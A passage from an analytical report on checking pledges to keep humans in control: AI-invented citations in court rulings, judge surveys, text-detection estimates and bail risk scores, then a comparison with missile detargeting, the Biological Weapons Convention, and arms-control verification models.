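False cases can also enter an order through a lawyer's draft. In June 2025 a state appeals court in Georgia threw out an order in a divorce dispute because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it, a common practice in American state courts. The wife pointed out the false cases on appeal. In such a case, the order could contain AI-generated reasoning even if the judge never used an AI tool.

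In India, a party to a property dispute challenged a civil judge's order because it cited rulings that nobody could find. The judge admitted using an AI tool and believing the rulings were real. In January 2026 the High Court of Andhra Pradesh left the order in place because it considered the result legally sound, but the Supreme Court soon took up the matter.

Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a lower court's order in November 2025 because it contained false quotations from two cases. The case appears in a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which by around then listed more than a thousand decisions worldwide about material invented by AI. Nearly all concern material submitted to courts. Of 50 entries dated from 4 to 17 November 2025, 48 involve lawyers or people representing themselves, one involves an expert witness, and one, the Colombian case, involves a judge. Judges write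 far fewer documents than litigants and probably check them better, but part of the difference must come from who reads them. An opponent and a judge both examine a lawyer's brief, and the judge can demand an explanation on the spot, whereas a judge's ruling gets the same scrutiny only if someone can afford to appeal.

False citations revealed the use of AI in all these cases except a criminal case from Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut. In June 2025 a judge there sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defense appealed on ordinary grounds, mainly that the evidence was weak and the police had gathered it improperly. While reading the judgment to answer those complaints, the appeal judges found a stray line: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

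A chatbot had evidently written the line to introduce its answer, and the judge had copied it along with the rest. Point IV was important because it rejected the defense's objections to the two main pieces of evidence, security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A.* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. Judge Carina Estefanía wrote that without the copied line the court would never have discovered the use of AI.

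She also noted that the court still didn't know which tool the judge had used or what he had asked it to do. He might have written the section himself and asked for a tidier version, as the word "re-edited" suggests, or he might have asked the chatbot to decide whether the evidence was admissible. The leftover line is consistent with both, but only the first is clearly compatible with a promise that judges make the decisions.

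### Known cases compared with actual use

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, give the best estimate of how many American judges use AI. In December 2025 they sent a survey to 502 federal judges, chosen at random from 1,738, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Both judges and their staff used AI most often for legal research.

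Neals and Wingate are the only federal judges known from these events to have issued AI-assisted orders bad enough to withdraw. The table compares this count of two with three estimates of how many federal judges have used AI.

| Assumption | Federal judges using AI | Users per known case |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who didn't reply are like those who did; any use counts | About 1,070 | About 535 |
| The same, but only weekly or daily use counts | About 390 | About 195 |
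| No judge who didn't reply has ever used AI; any use counts | About 240 | About 120 |

Even by the third estimate, which is almost certainly too low, there are more than a hundred users for each known case. But the ratio is weak evidence of how many judges have broken a promise. A judge can look up precedents with an AI search tool and still decide the case personally. In the survey, one in three judges allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, and only about a fifth formally banned it.

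The comparison has other weaknesses. Judges who were enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, and those embarrassed about using it may have kept quiet. Only six appeals judges took part. Jaitley and colleagues also left out judges on senior status, a form of semi-retirement that Wingate has since taken. Judges also can't report what their staff hide from them, so Neals would presumably have answered in June 2025 that nobody in his chambers used ChatGPT.

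A better measure would divide the discovered violations by all the rulings in which software had replaced the judge's own judgment, but nobody knows how many of those there are. The survey does show that outsiders can learn more about the extent of AI use from a confidential questionnaire than they have from years of scandals, though litigants can't learn anything from it about a particular ruling.

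### What text detection can establish

Detection software uses word choice and sentence patterns to estimate whether a machine wrote a text, so it might catch a draft with no factual errors. Early detectors were inaccurate. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 recognized only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, and the company withdrew it within six months.

The best AI-text detectors have become much better. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several on nearly 2,000 passages, including news articles, reviews and résumés. The best commercial product almost never flagged human writing as AI or missed AI writing. Court rulings may be harder to check, because judges reuse stock phrases and paste in passages from the parties' briefs. If a lawyer wrote a brief with ChatGPT and a judge copied two paragraphs from it, a detector could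 correctly flag those paragraphs, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the judge had used AI.

Even a perfect detector could not check most human-control pledges, because they concern who makes a decision rather than who writes it up. Scheindlin said that in her chambers she discussed each issue with a clerk, who then drafted an opinion that reached the result she wanted. If the clerk had used a chatbot to write that draft, the text would look machine-made although a judge had decided the case. A judge who asked a chatbot who should win and then wrote the whole opinion by hand would come much closer to breaking the pledge, but a detector would find nothing. Detection is better suited to a pledge about drafting, such as the Federal Court of Canada's promise not to use AI to make its judgments without first consulting the public.

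Detection is more dependable for a large body of rulings than for one. Researchers don't have to classify any single text. They estimate what share of all the text came from machines by treating the whole as a mixture. Let *h* be how often a word appears in human writing, *m* how often it appears in AI writing of the same kind, and *α* the share of text that AI wrote. The word should then appear in the mixture with frequency

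*f* = (1 − *α*)*h* + *αm*

Solving for the share gives *α* = (*f* − *h*)/(*m* − *h*). Suppose a word appeared in 2 of every 1,000 sentences in a court's rulings before ChatGPT, and appears in 12 of every 1,000 when researchers ask a chatbot to draft rulings in the same cases. If the court's new rulings use it in 4 of every 1,000 sentences, AI wrote about 20% of the sentences. One word is too little evidence for a reliable estimate, so researchers combine many.

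Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University used this approach in 2024 on peer reviews submitted to AI conferences, and estimated that AI had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The same method would work well for courts because decades of published rulings provide a reliable record of how judges wrote before chatbots existed.

The estimate can be wrong if the court's style changes for another reason, such as a new template or a younger group of clerks. It can also be wrong because people pick up words from the AI text they read. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't identify a particular ruling to appeal. But it could contradict a court's claim that it doesn't use AI at all, and the court couldn't easily avoid detection by correcting its citations.

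### Comparing judges with a risk score

Some courts use software that gives a recommendation instead of a draft. If the court records the recommendation, outsiders can compare it with the ruling and count how often judges depart from it. This is useful because it examines the decision itself, whoever wrote the text.

Kentucky has provided one of the largest tests. A 2011 state law requires judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. The law made release without payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but a judge could override it.

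Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the change for her 2018 paper *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. Judges changed how they set bail when the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and over the following years the judges gradually returned toward their old habits. If they had always followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released at once without paying, but only about 29% were. Even if every one of those releases matched a recommendation, judges rejected more than two-thirds of the recommendations to release.

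This is strong evidence that the score was not deciding most cases. It is much weaker evidence that judges thought carefully, because a judge who ignores the score and sets the same bail as always is in control without giving the case much thought. Stevenson's results also illustrate why a promise of human control is not a promise of better decisions. Many of the people the judges kept in jail would have gone free if the software had decided.

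A low rate of departure from recommendations is as ambiguous as a high rate of approved drafts, but comparing judges helps. Suppose a court randomly assigns a thousand bail cases to each of two judges, and one departs from the recommendation 25% of the time and the other 1%. Differences between the cases can't explain such a gap, because random assignment gives both judges a similar mix. An outsider still couldn't tell whether the second judge had stopped reading the files, but would have good grounds for asking the court to run a test with planted errors.

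The method depends on someone keeping a record of the recommendation. Kentucky's pretrial agency produced the scores and kept them in its case records, so researchers could match them with the outcomes. When a judge privately asks a chatbot what to do, the only record of the answer may be in the judge's chatbot account.

Measuring how often judges depart from software can also discourage them from doing so. Several Chinese courts use software that warns when a draft judgment differs too much from those in similar cases. Court managers can then see which judges depart from the norm and ask them to justify it. A judge who expects those questions may find it easier to agree with the software, which would lower the count of departures and make human control look weaker.

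### Who may study the rulings

Most of these methods require outsiders to read rulings in bulk, and governments control that access. China once allowed more of it than most countries. Its Supreme People's Court opened a national website, China Judgments Online, in 2013 and soon required courts to publish most of their judgments there. The site grew to more than 100 million documents. But after 2020 courts published far fewer new ones each year and removed many old ones, including whole categories of politically sensitive cases. In late 2023 the Supreme People's Court announced a fuller database that only court staff could use.

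The Supreme People's Court defended the change by citing the privacy and safety of people named in judgments, and companies that had lost business because of old lawsuits. These are real harms. But the court had declared in December 2022 that AI must never replace judges in making decisions, however advanced the technology becomes, and with fewer published judgments, outsiders have less chance of finding out whether judges follow that rule.

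A French law of March 2019 supports the online release of court decisions but forbids anyone to reuse judges' names to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict how they work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiles of individual judges could expose them to pressure and help litigants seek out a favorable court.

The ban would make it a crime to publish the comparison of two bail judges described above if it named them. Researchers could still estimate how much AI text a whole court produces. Supporters of the law can argue that profiles of French judges would often mislead, because panels of three decide many cases and don't reveal how each member voted. But the easiest way to find a judge who approves every draft unread is to compare that judge with colleagues, and an average for the whole court could hide the difference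 between them.

Courts could also require judges to disclose their use of AI. The interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, only suggests that users consider whether to disclose it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Rules for lawyers can be stricter. After Grassley's inquiry began, John Cronan, a federal judge in New York, required lawyers in his courtroom to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had personally checked their filings.

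A Colombian case suggests that disclosure can help a higher court check how a judge used AI. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena ruled that an insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment, and included in the ruling his questions to ChatGPT and its answers. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024. Because the court could read the exchange, it could consider whether ChatGPT had replaced the judge's reasoning, and it concluded that this had not happened. The appeal judges in Esquel had no such record. But a disclosure rule works only if people follow it, and Neals's intern was already breaking a rule by using ChatGPT.

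The Esquel case tested whether a court may ask for this kind of record. The prosecutors wanted the conviction restored, and in March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that judges must give reasons that others can examine, but that their deliberation is secret and they don't have to list the materials or tools that led to those reasons. The court reasoned that judges would lose some of their independence if they had to account for everything they consulted or rejected. It sent the case to a new panel to consider the defense's original complaints.

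There is a good case for this secrecy. Judges need to test arguments they may abandon, and a losing party would search any record of their thinking for something to attack. A judge under political pressure is safer if the government can't demand the drafts. Courts also don't usually ask whether a clerk wrote a passage, as long as the judge adopts it. The ruling also follows the usual principle that a procedural fault should not overturn a trial's result unless it has harmed someone.

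Published reasons are now weaker evidence that a judge thought about the case. Writing several pages of relevant argument used to take effort, so a judge who had done it had probably considered the case, but a chatbot can now produce those pages in seconds. The Chubut court said in the same decision that human control of AI "must be real, critical and prior" to the ruling, and that the province's AI rules still bind judges. Yet it ruled out the inquiry that could show whether a judge had complied, at least as a ground for annulling a judgment.

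The judicial discipline process might offer a way around this. Chambers could keep their AI queries and answers for a few years, and only a judicial conduct body investigating a specific complaint could read them. The parties and the government would never see a judge's private reasoning, and a judge who had personally decided the case could prove it. But someone would first need grounds for a complaint, which an accurate, well-written draft rarely provides.

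## Two older promises without inspection: missile targeting and biological weapons

Most human-control pledges are only a few years old, so it is too early to know how many governments will keep them. Two older promises, neither of which provided for inspections, have a longer record. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents promised to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries, and in 1972 governments agreed to give up biological weapons. Nobody has shown that either side broke the missile promise, but the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons agreement on a huge scale.

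### The 1994 promise to stop aiming missiles

In the *Moscow Declaration* of 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would order the "detargeting" of their strategic nuclear missiles, to take effect by 30 May. The declaration has no clause on checking whether either side complies. It also does not limit how many missiles each side has or how quickly crews can fire them.

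A long-range missile steers itself to coordinates stored in its onboard computer. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), three of the four American missile types (Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper) no longer held any target data after the change. The older computer in the fourth type, Minuteman III, needed a constant alignment reference, so crews gave it a point in the open ocean. FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News* records the Pentagon's announcement on 31 May 1994 that all 500 Minuteman IIIs were aimed at the sea. Crews could restore the old targets in seconds to minutes.

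Outsiders know less about the Russian side. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Blair (1997) told a House subcommittee that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left their wartime targets in memory. He said the General Staff could re-aim all its silo-based missiles from its command posts in ten seconds. Russian officers gave longer times. General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded the land-based missiles, told CBS that re-aiming most of them would take a matter of minutes. In *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, Waller (1997) reported that an admiral had said submarine missiles would take up to an hour.

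The Russian journalist Pavel Felgenhauer doubted that Russia had needed to change much. In *Strategic Detargeting*, written for The Moscow Times as the deadline passed, he reasoned that the Soviet Union had needed plans for wars against four nuclear powers, so its missiles probably received their targets along with the launch order. Blair described missiles that stored several targets each. So they disagreed about whether a Russian missile in its silo normally contained a target, which is what the promise was about.

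Neither government could check the other's targeting, since satellites can't read a missile's computer and a crew could reload the targets as soon as an inspector left. Sergeyev told CBS that the two countries had no verification system and were relying on "total confidence to one another". Defense Secretary William Perry conceded the same point in a July 1996 letter to Congress, quoted in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* (1997).

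### Where a missile launched by accident would land

Supporters of the promise mainly argued that it made accidents less dangerous. If a fault launched an American missile, it would fall into the sea instead of destroying a Russian city. Felgenhauer accepted this argument, although he thought the promise did nothing about deliberate war. In March 1997, Clinton's former national security adviser, Anthony Lake, went further and claimed that detargeting had greatly reduced the chance of an accidental Russian launch. He was wrong, because a missile's target has no effect on whether it launches.

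Blair disputed even the narrower argument about Russian missiles. He testified that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or London. An American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean, but a crew that wanted to start a war could easily re-aim it first. If Blair was right, Russia could keep its promise as long as its missiles stayed in their silos, but the promise would give no protection against an accidental launch, which was its purpose. Blair had been right about Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, so his account deserves some weight. But it rested on his own research, and he acknowledged that nobody knew for sure what Russia had done.

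Critics objected most to how American officials described the promise. J. Michael Waller of the American Foreign Policy Council, a conservative research group, counted 147 times by the end of 1996 when Clinton or his senior officials had told the public that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States. In at least 33 of these statements, Clinton or Vice President Al Gore said that no nuclear missiles at all were aimed at the country, although China had turned down a similar agreement. On 26 January 1995, the day after a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian nuclear alert, Clinton repeated on television that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States.

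Curt Weldon, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, feared that voters who believed Clinton would see no need for missile defense. Weldon and Waller both supported missile defense, so they had a reason to discredit the promise. But Clinton stated as fact something his defense secretary had said nobody could verify. He could truthfully have said that the United States had removed its targets and that Russia said it had done the same.

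According to the House debate record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Weldon proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 1997. It would have required Clinton to certify to Congress whether the United States could verify where a Russian missile was aimed, how long re-aiming would take, and whether a missile launched by accident would re-aim itself. Weldon overstated the amendment in his speech, telling members that the president would have to certify that no missiles were pointed at America.

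Ronald Dellums, who led the opposition, agreed that nobody could verify the targeting. He objected that a president can't certify what nobody knows, such as exactly how long Russia would need to re-aim a missile. He preferred an ordinary report, along with new efforts to make targeting verifiable. Weldon acknowledged that the Pentagon had already reported to Congress that it couldn't check. The noes appeared to have won the voice vote, but Weldon demanded a recorded vote, which the chairman postponed. A certificate could only have made it more embarrassing for Clinton to keep repeating his claim, because it wouldn't have produced any new evidence about Russian missiles.

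### Similar promises by Britain, China and Russia

Other governments adopted the idea. Britain detargeted its missiles without asking for anything in return, and China and Russia exchanged a similar promise in 1994. At a ceremony with NATO leaders in Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin said he would remove the warheads from weapons aimed at the countries present. Removing warheads would have been a far bigger step than detargeting, and outsiders might have been able to check it. The White House said it would ask what he meant, and the same day Clinton's national security adviser described the announcement as another case of detargeting.

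In June 1998 Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, agreed not to aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. According to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*, China had previously insisted that the United States also promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but Clinton said he had not changed American policy on that. Clinton also repeated Lake's mistake by saying the agreement would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch.

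Ten days later the Pentagon said that it knew of no details worked out between the two sides, and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The United States had therefore promised China something it was already doing. Waller (1998), in *No nukes pointed this way?*, pointed out that asking China to stop aiming missiles at American cities contradicted Clinton's earlier assurances that nobody was.

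The targeting promises did not require either country to give up its war plans. FAS's *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study*, from 2009, describes both countries as still having detailed plans to strike each other, with close to 2,000 warheads on alert. A senior Russian legislator insisted at the time that Russia "strictly adheres to" the 1994 agreement. He may well have been right, since Russia could comply with the agreement and still have such plans.

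Checking a stronger promise might have brought its own risks. In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006), the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig argues that taking missiles off alert in a way that rivals could verify would probably make an accident more likely. He recommends that both countries keep their forces at low readiness without revealing their alert status. One reason is that a country whose missiles are visibly off alert may rush to make them ready in a crisis, and its rival could mistake the rush for preparation to attack.

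### Why the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors

At the same summit, Clinton and Jiang called for a "practical and effective compliance mechanism" for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). The convention had no such mechanism, and by then the Soviet Union was known to have violated it.

Biological weapons cause disease with living organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, or with the poisons that organisms produce. Richard Nixon gave up the American program in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought the weapons were of little use in battle, because infected soldiers can keep fighting for days and a change of wind can carry the germs the wrong way. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Continuing the program might even have harmed American security by showing poorer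 countries a cheap way to kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb. The United States therefore stood to gain little, and perhaps to lose, by breaking a ban.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or peaceful purpose. But the same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and researchers need some anthrax to test an anthrax vaccine. So an inspector would often have to judge what people intended to do with equipment they were allowed to have.

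The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspections on its territory. American officials doubted that inspectors could find a hidden biological weapons program, and they had little to lose from a weak treaty because Nixon had already ended the American program. Under the treaty, a government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

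The weak point in this reasoning was that the Soviet Union was much more tempted to cheat than the United States. In the early 1970s, leading Soviet scientists persuaded the government that genetic engineering could produce more effective weapons, such as germs that resisted antibiotics. Once the United States had dropped out, a successful Soviet program would also have no American rival. But many Soviet scientists didn't believe the United States had kept its promise, although it had. Ken Alibek, who became the second-highest official in the Soviet program, later wrote that he had thought the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991.

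### The Soviet program and how outsiders found it

Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines. It did some of that work, which provided cover for developing weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. Alibek estimated that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, and that its factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year if war came. The Soviet military also had its own laboratories.

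The first strong public clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The US government asked for an explanation in March 1980, and outside experts disagreed about the cause for years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, at first found the meat story plausible.

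Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them. This was strong evidence of a leak, but it took more than a decade to collect. The leak alone also didn't prove a violation, because the convention allows defensive research.

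In 1981, during the long argument over Sverdlovsk, the United States accused the Soviet Union, probably wrongly, of supplying toxin weapons to its allies in Southeast Asia. It cited yellow spots that villagers had found on leaves, which Meselson and other scientists concluded were bee droppings. The US government never withdrew the accusation, which made it easier for Moscow to dismiss the accurate one about Sverdlovsk.

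Western governments learned the scale of the program from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. London and Washington raised his account with Mikhail Gorbachev but kept it from the public. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* describes how they found a chamber with dented metal that seemed built for testing explosives. Their Soviet hosts blamed the dents on workmen's hammers. The visitors left convinced that Pasechnik was telling the truth, but they had no confession and no way to force one.

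In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Yeltsin admitted that the program had continued in violation of the convention, ordered an end to it, and acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Alibek moved to the United States later that year and described the program in much more detail.

A rough calculation shows how little protection a large number of insiders gave. If 30,000 people worked at Biopreparat for the 14 years between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's escape, there was one defector of his importance in 420,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a program with 500 workers would have had about a one in 60 chance of such a defection over the same period. The rate must have varied a great deal among workers, since most knew only a small part of the program and few were allowed to travel. Senior officials like Pasechnik knew far more, and a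 smaller program might have had a larger share of them.

### Attempts to add inspections

After Yeltsin's admission, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States in September 1992 to exchange visits, but it never let the visitors into its main military biological sites, and the arrangement collapsed within a few years. In the mid-1990s the House of Representatives voted 244 to 180 to withhold money for destroying former Soviet nuclear weapons unless Clinton could certify that Russia had no offensive biological program, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. House Passes Provisional Russia Aid Cut* reported. Unlike Weldon's amendment, this measure made funding depend on the certification, but Clinton would have had no better way to find out whether Russia had such a program. Russian officials later went back to denying that there had been an offensive program. Since 2021 the US State Department has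 said that Russia has one now, which Russia also denies.

The convention's members began negotiating an inspection agreement in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft under which governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them at random, and members could request investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its objection was a form of the transparency–security trade-off that also covered commercial secrets. The US negotiator argued that a cheat could easily evade the inspectors, while honest countries would risk exposing their defensive research and their companies' trade secrets.

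The Soviet case partly supports both sides of that dispute. Biopreparat's factories were so large that regular visits would have forced the Soviet Union to hide or redesign a great deal of equipment. Yet a defector had revealed what the visitors of 1991 should look for, and their hosts still admitted nothing. A modern program could also be much smaller. Random visits might therefore have made cheating slower and more expensive without providing proof that everyone would accept.

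Negotiators have not found a replacement, and in 2026 the convention still has no inspectors. In December 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including its verification, and asked it to finish before the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. Two years later they came close to creating a scientific advisory body and another body to help countries with biological research and disease control, but did not reach the required consensus. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

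### Why the two promises turned out differently

Both promises were easy to sign. Clinton and Yeltsin gave up almost nothing, Nixon had already given up the weapons, and the Soviet leaders intended to keep theirs. Much of the difference in what followed came from how much there was to gain by cheating. A Russian general who secretly left his missiles aimed at America would have cut ten seconds, or about 1%, from Russia's 15-minute response from warning to launch, by Blair's figures. The Soviet biological program offered a type of weapon that the country's main rival no longer had.

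| | Missile targeting | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **What secret cheating could gain** | Seconds or minutes in a launch | New weapons that the main rival had given up |
| **What a cheat had to hide** | Coordinates in missile computers | Factories, test sites and tens of thousands of workers |
| **How the truth emerged** | Officers and researchers explained how to undo the change; nobody has shown publicly what Russian missiles contained | An accident, a defector, then an admission by a new government |
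| **What the promise changed** | The settings of American missiles; possibly where a Russian missile launched by accident would land | Biological weapons became illegal for members; the Soviet program moved behind civilian cover |

The evidence that the biological weapons promise was broken is stronger than the evidence that the targeting promise was kept. An accident in an anthrax program can kill people, but coordinates in a missile's memory do no visible harm unless somebody launches the missile. Russia could have broken its targeting promise for decades, and the public record would look the same. Russia had little to gain from breaking the promise, which is a better reason to think it complied than the lack of any scandal.

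The nuclear human-control pledges of the 2020s closely resemble the targeting promise, because both concern the hidden workings of a launch system, which a government could change in a crisis. Blair's missile also shows why a system's behavior during a failure matters. A launch system might normally wait for an officer but act by itself after losing contact with headquarters.

However, states may be more tempted to break a promise not to automate a launch than a promise about targeting. Automation could help guarantee retaliation, which is the purpose of Perimeter, and that is worth much more than the few seconds saved by leaving a missile aimed. Even if Russia kept its targeting promise, that is weak evidence that it or any other state would keep a promise not to automate a launch, unless the state also thought automation too dangerous to want.

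Promises about choosing targets more closely resemble the biological weapons treaty. Armies are allowed to own target-selection software, just as laboratories are allowed to own tanks for growing bacteria, and a violation depends on how they use them. One side can also misjudge how tempted the other is to cheat. A general who thinks careful review improves his strikes may assume that an enemy under heavier pressure agrees, much as American officials underestimated what Soviet scientists hoped to gain from biological weapons.

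Breaking a targeting promise takes much less preparation than building Biopreparat did. A commander can tell officers to spend 20 seconds on each target instead of 20 minutes, without adding buildings or staff. But those officers take part in real attacks every day, while Biopreparat's staff were preparing for a war that didn't happen. The Israeli officers who described Lavender spoke to a journalist within six months of the start of the Gaza war. Unlike Pasechnik, they lived in a country with independent newspapers, so the political system may explain more of the difference in how soon insiders spoke than the type of promise does.

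Promises to keep humans in court decisions are not much like either case, because the person with the most reason to object usually receives the ruling and can appeal. The families in Sverdlovsk had nothing comparable, and the KGB took away the hospital records after the outbreak.

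## Are pledges easier to make when cheating cannot be detected?

Like the two older promises, the human-control pledges of the 2020s have no inspectors. Governments may promise most readily when nobody could catch them cheating, but that depends largely on whether anyone gives something in return for the promise.

### Why an undetectable pledge is cheap, and why few would pay for one

A government that keeps its pledge gives up the value of the forbidden conduct, *a*. If it breaks the pledge and is caught, it faces a penalty, *F*, such as the collapse of a treaty or a rival's decision to respond in kind. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected loss from breaking the pledge is *pF*. A government that considers only these losses will choose the smaller one.

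Suppose an army would gain 10 by skipping human review of its targets and lose 50 if outsiders found out. If outsiders had a 40% chance of finding out, the expected loss would be 20, so the army would keep its pledge and give up the 10. If the chance were 10%, the expected loss would be only 5, and the army would cheat. If outsiders could never find out, the army could make the pledge and still gain the 10. Governments have little reason to refuse a promise that sounds good and makes them give up nothing, so pledges that outsiders cannot check should be common.

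This argument applies only to governments that are willing to cheat. An honest government gives up the full 10 whether or not anyone is checking, so poor detection doesn't make the pledge easier for it to make.

Detection also matters less if the penalty is small. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the Soviet Union broke two arms agreements with the United States, partly by building the Krasnoyarsk radar, and that neither agreement collapsed as a result. The two countries still negotiated the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and they did not settle the older violations until 1989. A government that expects such leniency may be almost as willing to make a pledge when cheating can be detected as when it cannot.

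The main objection is that poor detection makes a pledge less valuable to the partner who has to rely on it, even as it makes the pledge easier to make. Suppose China offered to keep computers out of its launch decisions if the United States canceled a missile-defense program. Nobody could see whether China had kept its promise, even though everyone could see whether the United States had stopped building interceptors. The United States would probably refuse, or offer very little in return.

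Each argument fits a different kind of promise. The fact that cheaters risk little can help explain why officials make statements for which they get nothing in return, such as Admiral Cooper's assurance about strikes in Iran. As far as the public record shows, neither Biden nor Xi gave up anything in return for their joint statement on nuclear weapons either.

The partner's objection applies better to bargains. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which should have been the easiest to ban if poor detection made bargains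 easier.

### A model of agreements without inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models the partner's problem mathematically. Two states bargain repeatedly over disputed issues. One could build new weapons, which would let it demand better terms. The other can offer it better terms now in exchange for not building them, or take costly action against it, such as sanctions, an arms buildup of its own or war.

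If the first state accepts an offer, it decides whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs money, and if it fails, the state can try again in the next round. If the rival discovers the attempt, it withdraws its better terms and both sides act as they would have without an agreement.

In an unmonitored agreement, which Coe and Vaynman call a "closed deal", neither side opens itself to inspection. The rival still has its spies and satellites, so unmonitored doesn't mean undetectable. In slightly simplified notation, such an agreement can work exactly when

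*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | How much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| *λ* | The chance that one round's attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| *k* | The cost of one round's attempt | 0.1 |
| *τ* | The chance that the rival detects an attempt without inspections | Varies |
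| *S* | What the two sides together gain from the agreement, compared with what they would have after it collapsed | 6 |
| *W* | The arming side's future payoff once it has the new weapons | Only *W* − *V* matters |
| *V* | The arming side's future payoff once its rival has caught and punished it | Only *W* − *V* matters |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from one attempt minus the cost of the attempt. Coe and Vaynman measure the gain against the payoff after punishment, so this differs slightly from the temptation in earlier sections, which is the gain from a breach that nobody notices.

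The left-hand side is the cheat's expected loss. Its rival can offer a reward of at most *S* for restraint, since a larger reward would leave the rival better off without the agreement. The cheat loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it. This happens with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*).

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 per round. With *δ* at 0.95, all the future rounds together are worth 20, so an *S* of 6 is 30% of that total. Now let success be worth 10 more than punishment. The temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.85. If the rival can't detect any attempts, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.57, which is too little to deter cheating. The agreement starts to work when *τ* reaches about 0.055.

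If success is worth only 4 more than punishment, the temptation falls to 0.28. The expected loss of 0.57 outweighs this even if the rival never detects an attempt. The last row of the table uses the larger temptation again but halves what the two sides gain from agreeing.

| *W* − *V* | *S* | Temptation | Expected loss if *τ* = 0 | Lowest *τ* at which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.57 | About 0.055 |
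| 4 | 6 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.285 | About 0.22 |

These values are only illustrative. In the full model, *S* depends on the other quantities, particularly on whether the rival would fight a buildup or tolerate it. If the rival would tolerate it, an agreement saves only the cost of the weapons, and *S* may be very small.

With a detection probability of only 0.055 per round, a state that kept trying to arm would have about a 67% chance of succeeding before its rival noticed. The agreement still works because the state would lose its reward when it succeeded.

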